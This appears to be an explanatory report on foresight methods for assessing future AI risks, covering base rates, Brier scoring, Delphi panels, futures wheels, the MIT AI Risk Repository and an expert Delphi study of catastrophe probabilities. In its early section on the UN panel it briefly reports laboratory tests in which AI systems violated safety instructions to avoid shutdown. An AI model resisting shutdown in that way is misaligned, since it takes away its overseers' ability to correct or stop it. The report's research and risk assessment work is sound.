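# Foresight Methods for Identifying Future AI Risks: Expert Panels and Structured Scenarios

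## Why future AI risks need methods other than counting past harms

Foresight is the organised study of what could happen, used to prepare for several possible futures rather than to predict one. Governments, companies and researchers apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the harms that worry them most have not happened yet, so nobody can rank them by counting past cases. They mainly use expert panels, which collect judgements (often probabilities) from people with relevant knowledge, and structured scenarios, which describe in detail how a future could unfold.

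Deepfake fraud can be counted. The fraudster uses AI to imitate a real person's face or voice, for example to phone a grandmother as her grandson in trouble. In 2025 the US Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These complaints also include scams run with chatbot-written messages, but the FBI breaks down the losses by type of scam. Victims lost $632 million to fake investments, which scammers often promote with AI-generated videos of celebrities, and over $5 million to "distress" calls, including those that use a cloned voice. An analyst could use these figures as a starting point for estimating next year's losses.

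There are no past cases of an AI-caused catastrophe to count, if catastrophe is defined for now as an event in which AI plays a decisive part and a million people die (studies use different thresholds). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists and experts, describes documented harms such as deepfake sexual abuse and AI-assisted cyberattacks, as well as catastrophic outcomes that "may" follow if capabilities keep advancing faster than risk management. For those outcomes, the panel has to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Such tests are a reason to take loss of control seriously, but they do not show how often it would happen. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said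 that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, a statement compatible with a probability of either 1% or 50%.

### Risk, base rates and the trouble with zero

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A $500 harm that strikes one person in ten each year and a $5 million harm that strikes one in 100,000 each year both have an expected annual cost of $50 per person, but few people would prepare for them in the same way.

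For a recorded harm, the probability usually starts from a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in the past. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on a survey of more than 5,100 US adults, estimates that 6% of adults, about 15 million people, fell victim to a financial scam that year, with or without AI. A forecaster who knows nothing else about an American adult should therefore start at about 6% for the coming year, then adjust up if scammers are getting better tools or down if banks start blocking more transfers. The survey also measures severity. The estimated total of $68 billion comes to roughly $270 for every adult in the country. Although 56% of scams cost the victim $500 or less, the average loss was $5,578, because even a crime this common includes rare losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

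Records of past AI harms are incomplete. The FBI warns that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, and notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total, of which victims linked $632 million to AI. That gap is weak evidence of undercounting, because most of those scams may not have used AI. But when cases exist, researchers can check the undercount by surveying a random sample of people or auditing a few hundred complaints. Neither check is possible for harms that have not happened yet.

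The absence of past AI catastrophes is only weak evidence about future risk. Suppose a catastrophe had the same probability p every year, and the years were independent. The chance of going n years without one would then be (1 − p)ⁿ. Chatbots have been in mass use for about four years. Setting (1 − p)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.53, so four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above 53% at the usual 95% level. Annual probabilities of one in two and one in a billion are both consistent with that record. The assumption of a constant p is also doubtful, since the systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not.

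A forecaster can borrow a base rate from elsewhere, such as past pandemics, nuclear accidents or the side effects of earlier technologies. Each gives a different rate, and no dataset shows which of them advanced AI resembles, so someone has to judge. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for AI risks as uneven, with robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media but a reliance on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for risks that future capabilities may bring. They add that even for AI-generated scams and fraud, systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited.

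### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument against waiting for better records comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* and is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody knows what the effects will be. Later, the effects are plain, but businesses, jobs, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

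Both international reports describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which evidence about AI's effects arrives more slowly than new capabilities do. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is therefore a reason to gather whatever information one can before records of harm exist, though it does not justify acting early in every case.

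Unaided intuition is a poor guide to future AI risks. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) reviews decades of psychology research showing that people undervalue distant outcomes, misread systems with feedback, overlook failures that cascade across systems, and neglect rare but extreme events. An AI catastrophe could involve all four difficulties. A formal procedure is therefore better than a conversation among a few clever people, because it can reduce these errors, though it cannot eliminate them.

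Collingridge advised decision-makers to favour options that they could still correct easily once they learned more, rather than rely on better prediction. This is a fair challenge to foresight, and the better exercises therefore produce plans that people can revise.

### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight exercises

A forecast states a probability or range for a defined outcome by a defined date. A hypothetical example is "There is a 5% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack causes more than $100 billion in damage before 1 January 2030." On that date, somebody can check whether such an attack happened and score the forecaster.

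A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold. Planners usually write several and attach no probability to any of them. One might describe a 2029 in which hospitals and ports have all handed their computer maintenance to the same AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), and an attacker finds a flaw that the agents share. Nobody claims that this will happen, so the scenario has not failed if 2029 turns out differently. Readers can judge it only by whether it was useful, for instance whether it exposed a dependency that the hospitals had missed. This lets planners explore futures they think unlikely, but it also makes a bad scenario very hard to catch.

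A foresight exercise is the whole project, and may contain forecasts, scenarios, both or neither. It might produce a ranked list of risks or a set of contingency plans. Anyone can score its forecasts once their dates have passed. The rest is judged by whether it helped people make better decisions, which is much harder to establish. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues present capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute alongside four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

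Some advocates of foresight distrust forecasting. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that predictions often present the future as fixed and so leave little room to shape it. This criticism is less fair when a forecast gives a probability rather than a certainty, since a 5% forecast still leaves a 95% chance that the event won't happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND study that language models drafted and researchers directed and checked. It makes the more practical objection that a 20% forecast alone gives decision-makers little information about whether a particular action would change that probability. It recommends conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else happens, such as a new treaty or a cut in investment. It also recommends preparing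 for plausible and consequential outcomes without waiting for agreement on their probability, as defence planners do with contingencies.

### How to score a probability

Suppose one forecaster gives an event 20% and another gives it 5%. The event happens. Both had called it unlikely, so were both wrong?

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

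Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every number, so readers should check which version a study uses.)

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

The 20% forecaster scores clearly better than the 5% forecaster if the event happens, and worse by less than 0.04 if it doesn't. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance is 20%, someone who says 20% expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 (lower is better), while someone who says 5% expects about 0.18. If the true chance is 5%, the 5% forecaster expects about 0.05 and the 20% forecaster expects 0.07.

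Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A second forecaster says 80% on 20 questions, of which 16 come true, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 come true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.07, because the answers separate likely events from unlikely ones.

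Comparing forecasters by their results requires many resolved questions. Suppose the 20% and 5% forecasters gave those same answers to a long run of independent questions. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 35 questions if the events truly occur 5% of the time, and after about 115 if they occur 20% of the time. An AI catastrophe provides only one question, and there may be no one left to score the answers. Researchers can score the same people on other questions that resolve sooner and hope that the skill carries over, but even those are scarce for long-range AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of attempts to predict when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) will arrive.

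### Where the methods came from

The methods predate concern about AI and grew out of a similar problem. In the early 1950s no one had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. At RAND, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to act as a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs would be needed to cut American munitions output by a given amount. They questioned the experts separately over several rounds, giving them information between rounds. This became the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described publicly in 1963. A year later Helmer and Theodore Gordon were using it to forecast decades ahead on subjects including automation.

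Herman Kahn, also at RAND in the 1950s, wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and proceed, and took the word "scenario" for these accounts from the film business. The oil company Shell brought the technique into corporate planning. By the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell were giving managers scenarios that included a sharp rise in the price of oil. In late 1973, Arab producers cut supplies and the price roughly quadrupled. The episode made scenario planning famous, though much of the evidence that the scenarios helped Shell comes from its own planners.

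Researchers applied both methods to AI in the late 2010s. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when machines would outperform people. In 2017 a workshop in Oxford examined how criminals and states could abuse AI. Its participants published the results in 2018 as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which includes short scenarios of attacks. Grace's team has since repeated its survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 round put the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task at 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 round. Forecasts that shift this much in a year are weak evidence about dates. Governments have taken up the work too. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures meets every six to eight weeks and uses scenarios to help governments prepare for AI's long-term effects.

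### The usual sequence of an exercise

Exercises differ considerably, and many skip a step, but the full sequence is fairly standard. Organisers first collect candidate risks from published research, early warning signs, databases of past incidents and participants' own ideas. They search broadly because a risk left off the list will not be assessed later.

Next, experts judge how likely and how severe each risk is. The organisers have to define each risk and set dates for it, or two people who both answer "10%" may be talking about different events. The group then explores how the risks that look most serious or most disputed could unfold: what would have to happen first, who could interrupt them, and what would make them worse.

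Finally, the group chooses which signs to watch for. Useful signs are observable well before the harm and would change somebody's plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples for planners who assume that very capable AI is still far off. They argue that these planners would have to revise their assumptions if AI systems completed multi-week software projects on their own or automated more than half of AI research.

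## How candidate risks are found and sorted

A panel can rank only the risks on its list, and omissions are hard to notice later because the finished ranking doesn't show what was left out.

Organisers can collect risks that others have published, ask a group of experts for suggestions, or run structured exercises to identify consequences nobody has written down. Large projects often combine these methods.

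### Collecting risks from published lists

To build the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered documents that classify AI risks and copied out every category they found. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into 7 domains and 24 subdomains.

The researchers searched academic papers and preprints by keyword, followed citations in both directions and asked experts what they had missed, which produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from their early screening decisions ranked the most promising records first. They stopped screening after 7,945 records, when the rest were unlikely to add much, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 31, for a total of 74. Only 21 of the first 43 came from the keyword search, so keywords alone would have missed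 the other 22.

The team sorted the entries by trying to place each one in an existing classification and changing the headings until the entries fitted. This helps because people can use the same word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a chatbot leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens, and a panel that rates "privacy" without a definition may mix the two.

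The team also classified the entries by cause. Of those it could classify, 62% concern harm after a system's release and 13% concern harm before it. These shares don't show how likely or severe a risk is, because they reflect what people have written about, and the same risk can appear in dozens of documents. Slattery and colleagues did not estimate likelihood or severity, but a panel of 272 experts later rated 24 AI risks on both in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

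The repository is most useful for finding gaps. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 20, so an organisation that borrows a single published list should expect to miss about two-thirds of them. The repository also has gaps, because the team excluded non-English documents and those about a single sector, such as medicine. No one outside the team has tested whether independent readers would put the same risk under the same subdomain.

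### Asking a group of experts

In 2023, OECD staff drew candidate items from research and earlier discussions, and members of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures added to them and checked them. The OECD then surveyed the members on 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions.

Members rated each item from 0 to 10 on two scales. "Importance" covered the size of an effect and its probability, and a score of 8 meant the item was among the most important issues for governments. "Actionability" measured how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make if they had the political will. The OECD plotted the results on a grid with four quarters. Items that scored high on both scales were "policy opportunities", and important items that governments would find hard to influence needed "heightened attention". The OECD also calculated how much members disagreed on each item,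 because an average of 6 can come from general agreement or from half the members choosing 3 and half choosing 9.

Combining size and probability in one score saves time, but a score of 8 could then mean either a moderate harm that is almost certain or a disaster that is very unlikely. The second scale, actionability, can also distort priorities. OECD staff chose items for their sketches of desirable and undesirable futures by taking the top 20% by importance and keeping those in the upper half for actionability. This would have excluded a grave risk that governments could barely influence. Members saw this problem and asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability does not mean low priority.

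By June 2024 the OECD counted 38 risks, five fewer than before, along with 21 benefits and 66 policy options, or 125 items in all. The meeting papers include no explanation for the missing five risks and no formula for turning scores into a shortlist. The OECD's final report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), lists ten priority risks, ten priority benefits and ten policy priorities. One of the risks is "manipulation, disinformation, fraud and resulting harms to democracy", which suggests that the group merged narrower items as well as dropping weaker ones.

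The other nine risks are:

- sophisticated cyberattacks
- races between developers
- AI systems with misaligned objectives
- concentration of power
- incidents in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments that cannot keep up with the technology
- opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
- worsening inequality

The ten benefits include faster scientific progress and better healthcare, and the policy priorities include clearer liability rules and bans on some uses. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of the report, numbers the risks but gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close the eleventh risk came to making the list. It also describes all ten as "present today", which is strange for a search for future risks. Some members had warned of this when they saw the early survey results, arguing that people favour what they already know.

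### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new risks or opportunities. The scanners first agree on a subject, a period and a set of sources, which for AI might include preprints, patents, job advertisements and criminals' online forums. They record anything that looks new, group related signs, and ask what would happen if each group grew. Experts then discard signs that are already well known or would change little. Some scanners question experts instead of searching documents. The OECD (2023), for instance, held a closed workshop at which its staff asked leading AI technologists about possible developments and risks.

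The main difficulty is deciding how much evidence should put a risk on the list. If one odd laboratory result is enough, most listed risks will never materialize, but if scanners wait for several independent signs, the warning may come too late. In one successful scan, William Sutherland and colleagues listed microplastic pollution in 2010 among 15 emerging issues in conservation, years before most people had heard of it. But a single success does not show that a method is accurate, because accuracy also depends on how many of its other warnings were false alarms.

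### The futures wheel

A futures wheel helps people look past the immediate effects of a change. They write the change in the middle of a page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" The answers form a ring of first-order consequences. They then ask the same question about each answer to get second-order consequences. They usually stop after a third round, in which they look for systemic effects (effects on whole institutions, markets or societies).

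Suppose the change at the centre of a futures wheel is a soft toy with a chatbot inside. Children start to confide in the toy, which is a first-order effect. Parents and teachers then hear less about children's troubles, which is a second-order effect. If millions of families own such toys, child-protection services could lose one of their main sources of warning. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If three steps each have a 50% chance, given the steps before, the chance of all three is 12.5%. The wheel is a way to find candidate risks, but somebody still has to judge how likely they are.

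### What AI agents add

Fröhling and colleagues tested whether AI systems could fill in the wheel for four products: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app, so far only a concept, that would match people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. They used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks rather than benefits. Each copy worked alone through three rounds and then picked out the risks among its own answers. Another model removed duplicates.

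The researchers ran the procedure 30 times for each product. On average, a run produced 86 consequences for the toy, which were reduced to 27 distinct risks, and 110 for the griefbot, which were reduced to 47. For comparison, 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels individually. The experts found 7 to 17 risks per product without AI help and 23 to 32 with it. The laypeople found 14 to 20 without AI help.

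Other experts then rated the risks without knowing their origin. They judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. For people working without AI, the share ranged from 12% to 43%, except that all of the domain experts' risks from the assisted-dying app were judged systemic. The agents' share was high partly because they were told to look for systemic consequences in the last round and were given a definition of the term. Raters also considered the risks people identified more likely and more severe, though less original. The agents' advantage was breadth, and the study gives no reason to rank their risks higher.

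Seven senior specialists reviewed the agents' output for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app. They considered about three-quarters of the items systemic and found the output broad. They rejected some items, such as data breaches, as too general because they could happen with any AI product. They rejected others because the product was unlikely to cause them. One specialist, for example, doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion". The specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One imagined a child telling the toy about abuse and asked, "Will it ever reach the school or the police?" Another added risk was a grey market in drugs around the assisted-dying app.

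The specialists also mentioned electronic waste from discarded toys, but the agents' lists included no environmental risks, even though new items had almost stopped appearing after about 20 runs. When a list stops growing, more runs of the same model will add little, but whole subjects may still be missing. In a test of the first step, GPT-5, a stronger model, produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini, but its answers also included almost no environmental effects. Fröhling and colleagues recommend agents for breadth and people for judgement. They also warn that early AI suggestions may narrow what people think of, so it makes sense for experts to write down their own ideas before they see the agents' list.

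Many foresight practitioners already use AI for such work. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and of those, 60% used it for horizon scanning and 63% to develop scenarios. When users named its benefits, 39% of the answers were about saving time and only 12% about new ideas. Most used it as a research assistant, and very few had built it into the whole process. Respondents worried about invented facts, bias, and a tendency to draw on existing knowledge when the task is to look beyond it. They came from three professional networks and were probably keener on new tools than the field as a whole. The survey also recorded how useful practitioners think AI is, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether AI-assisted scans find risks that other scans miss.

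### How merging categories changes a ranking

The MIT repository lists fraud and disinformation separately, while the OECD groups them together. The OECD lists cyberattacks on their own, but the repository puts them in one subdomain with mass harm and the development or use of weapons. Neither grouping is wrong, but the choice affects the ranking.

Imagine that a panel estimates the chance that various events will each kill at least 1,000 people by 2035. The numbers here are invented. The panel gives 12% to a failure of AI in a critical system, 10% to an AI-assisted cyberattack, 8% to an AI-assisted biological or chemical attack, and 5% to an attack with autonomous weapons. If the three kinds of attack are independent, the chance of at least one is

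1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

| Rank | Separate categories | Attacks merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical-system failure, 12% | Cyberattacks and weapons, 21% |
| 2 | Cyberattack, 10% | Critical-system failure, 12% |
| 3 | Biological or chemical attack, 8% | |
| 4 | Autonomous weapons, 5% | |

Merging the attacks into one category changes the top risk, even though nobody has revised their estimate for any event. If the attacks aren't assumed to be independent, the merged probability could be anywhere from 10% to 23%, depending on how often they occur together. A merged category is always at least as likely as its most likely member, so broad categories tend to rise in a ranking by probability.

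Combining risks under one heading can lower the importance rating of the more serious one. An expert who gives biological attacks a 9 and cyberattacks a 6 may settle on 7.5 for the pair, which then ranks below a risk rated 8, though biological attacks alone would rank above it. A broad heading also leaves planners unsure what to do, because software updates help against cyberattacks, while checks on orders for synthetic DNA help against biological ones.

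A related problem is overlap, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge in their own domains. If an AI model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, the case fits both their heading for weapons and their heading for AI with dangerous capabilities. Both lists also mix causes with harms. Governance failure and competition between developers make many other risks worse, so an expert who fears an AI catastrophe might rate both causes and the catastrophe itself highly, counting one worry three times.

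Organisers can reduce these problems by defining each risk as an event with a threshold and a date, and by listing causes separately. They can also split or merge some categories and recalculate the ranking. If the leading risk changes, its original position depended partly on how the risks were grouped.

### Risks that nobody names

A list with clear categories can still omit some risks. The first public version of the MIT repository, in August 2024, had 23 subdomains. The team later added a heading for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, such as when trading agents collude or one agent's failure spreads to others. Only 7% of the documents cover these risks, and only 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. Ranking risks by how often authors mention them would put both near the bottom, however important they are.

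It helps to keep the list of candidate risks open to additions. According to the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database drew on 65 frameworks in December 2025 and 74 the following March. Panel organisers can let participants add risks before the rating begins, and can invite people who know particular settings, such as nurses or port managers. Specialists like these contributed the 19 additions in the study by Fröhling and colleagues.

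A method ecologists use to count animals can also give a rough estimate of how many risks have been missed. Two teams list risks without consulting each other. Suppose one finds 20 risks, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's risks, so its 25 may be about half of all the risks, which suggests a total of 50. Together the teams have named 35, leaving about 15 unnamed. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. AI experts read many of the same papers and share many of the same worries, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the true number of missing risks is probably higher.

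## Delphi panels: repeated anonymous rounds of expert judgement

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. When experts rate risks in an ordinary meeting, they tend to defer to senior colleagues, follow the majority and defend whatever they said first. Delphi organisers try to remove these pressures while still letting experts learn from each other.

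### How a Delphi study works

The organisers first recruit a panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend 5 to 20 people whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem, since specialists from a single field may share that field's blind spots. Larger panels are not necessarily more accurate; two experiments comparing panels of 3 to 11 people found no clear difference.

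The classic version starts with an open round in which panellists name the issues they think matter, and the organisers turn the answers into a questionnaire. The open round stops the organisers from setting the whole agenda, but most studies now skip it to save time. Panellists then fill in the questionnaire alone, so the first or most confident speaker cannot sway everyone else. Ideally, they also write down their reasons.

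Wording matters a great deal at this stage. In a 1940 survey, 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% still did when the question mentioned letting "radicals" hold meetings.

Next, the organisers send everyone a summary, usually the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, along with the reasons. They remove the names so that panellists judge an argument by its content rather than its author's reputation. The summary also gives quiet panellists as much weight as talkative ones. In a classic Delphi, the organisers ask for reasons only from people with unusually high or low answers. Rowe and Wright would ask everyone, because two people who both answer 10% may have different reasons.

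Panellists then answer again. They can change their minds without embarrassment, because the others don't know what they said before. The organisers repeat the cycle until the answers change little between rounds, which usually takes about three rounds. The panel can still be divided at that point, for example with half at 2% and the other half at 30%. Further rounds may then only push people to conform, and some panellists drop out each time. The organisers finish by taking the median or mean of the last answers, usually weighting everyone equally because they rarely know in advance whose judgement is best.

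### What the experiments show

Researchers have compared Delphi with simple averages of answers from people who respond once, without seeing anyone else's answer. Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate, two in which it was less accurate and two with no real difference. This count somewhat overstates the evidence for Delphi, because only five of the 12 studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven favoured Delphi by smaller margins or only under certain conditions.

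Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. In a ninth study, Delphi did better on almanac questions (facts such as the diameter of Jupiter), but meetings did better on forecasts. RAND ran experiments starting in 1968, with about 350 almanac questions and 14 groups of students. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not.

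Other ways of structuring a group may work just as well as Delphi. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats them. One alternative is the nominal group technique, in which people write their estimates alone, discuss them face to face, and then answer again in private. Of six comparisons with Delphi, two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

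One explanation for Delphi's gains is that well-informed people keep their answers while people who are guessing move towards the average. Suppose the true answer is 100. An expert says 100 and two guessers say 30 and 50, so the average is 60. If the guessers move halfway to the average, they say 45 and 55, and the new average is 67. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, the panellists who were more accurate at the start changed their answers less. But if the panellists who don't move are wrong, the same process makes the group less accurate. In a 1971 study of computer company staff and naval personnel, accuracy rose over the rounds on questions from the panel's own field and fell on other questions.

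The 1996 experiment also tested what panellists should see between rounds. Some saw only the group's average, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their answers, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The others made bigger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. A panellist who sees only the average can learn that she is in the minority, but not why the others disagree with her.

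It is hard to know how far these results apply to AI catastrophes. Most of the experiments used students, almanac questions and feedback without reasons, which Rowe and Wright consider unrepresentative of Delphi. Real experts who exchange arguments might do better. But a 1984 study found that Delphi improved estimates of when an event would happen, not whether it would happen, and the main question for AI catastrophes is whether they will happen. The evidence gives fair support for choosing Delphi over a committee meeting, but little for trusting a panel's probability of something that has never happened.

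### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland on the 24 risks in the MIT repository. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through their own database, nominations by other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. About two-thirds of those who named their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine people worked at leading AI companies.

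The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and one another's anonymous comments, with a summary at the top. The AI-written summary for the risk that AI systems pursue their own goals, for example, reported that some experts expected sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while others thought current systems had no real goals. The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. The main paper doesn't report how far the ratings moved, so readers can't tell whether the feedback changed many experts' minds.

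Experts rated only the risks they said they knew, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The researchers defined each level for ten areas of harm, including the three shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
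|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

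In the other seven areas, "catastrophic" meant:

- infrastructure collapse across a continent or the world
- property destruction of $100 billion or more
- environmental devastation of a continent or global ecological collapse
- a breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide, caused by toxic or malicious content
- systemic oppression on a global scale
- the abolition of human rights, or a rights catastrophe affecting millions across continents
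- a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy

The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Suppose an expert gives a risk 5 points for negligible harm, 15 for minor, 35 for substantial, 30 for severe and 15 for catastrophic. Her probability of catastrophe is 15%, and her expected severity is

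(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.35

The researchers averaged such answers across the experts who rated each risk.

### The most severe risks

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
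| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can cause mass harm, for example through deception, cyberattacks or weapons design, whether someone misuses them or they malfunction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

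The order within this list means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. To calculate the intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew new panels at random from the same experts, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and averaged each panel's answers. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on who took part. They do not account for the possibility that the whole panel is too worried or too relaxed.

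Ranking by average severity also understates some of the worst risks. The scale treats the step from negligible to minor harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, although the second step could mean a million more deaths. False information is in the top five, and the panel gave it a 12.8% probability of catastrophe. AI systems that pursue their own goals, at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%, are not in the top five. A government that cares mainly about preventing catastrophes should therefore rank the risks by their probability of catastrophe.

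Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% estimated probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more. The estimate for environmental harm came from the smallest group of raters.

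The experts expected mitigations to help more with some risks than with others. With mitigations, the probability for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, but for power centralisation it fell only from 18% to 11%. One expert explained that the companies building AI are often best placed to collect its benefits, which technical safeguards do little to change. The researchers caution that a large fall could mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or that its probability started high.

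The 10% line is only a reference point, and small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' summary, argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper cites US dam safety guidelines to support a similar claim. Engineers can check their estimates for dams against inspections and past failures, but there is no such check for these 24 estimates. The comparison still makes sense as a statement about priorities, because if the experts are even roughly right, current precautions fall far short of what other dangerous industries would accept.

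### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated seven groups for each risk, scoring their vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. Vulnerability covered how exposed a group is to AI and how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred. Responsibility covered whether the group ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm.

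People who use AI, and members of the public affected by it, typically scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability but no more than 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power and data scored lowest for vulnerability, typically 2. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors.

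Some panellists objected to putting so much responsibility on developers. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that a manufacturer who was held responsible for every stabbing would make only blunt knives. Another thought cloud providers deserved more of the blame, because many smaller developers switch on a provider's bias detection and trust it to work.

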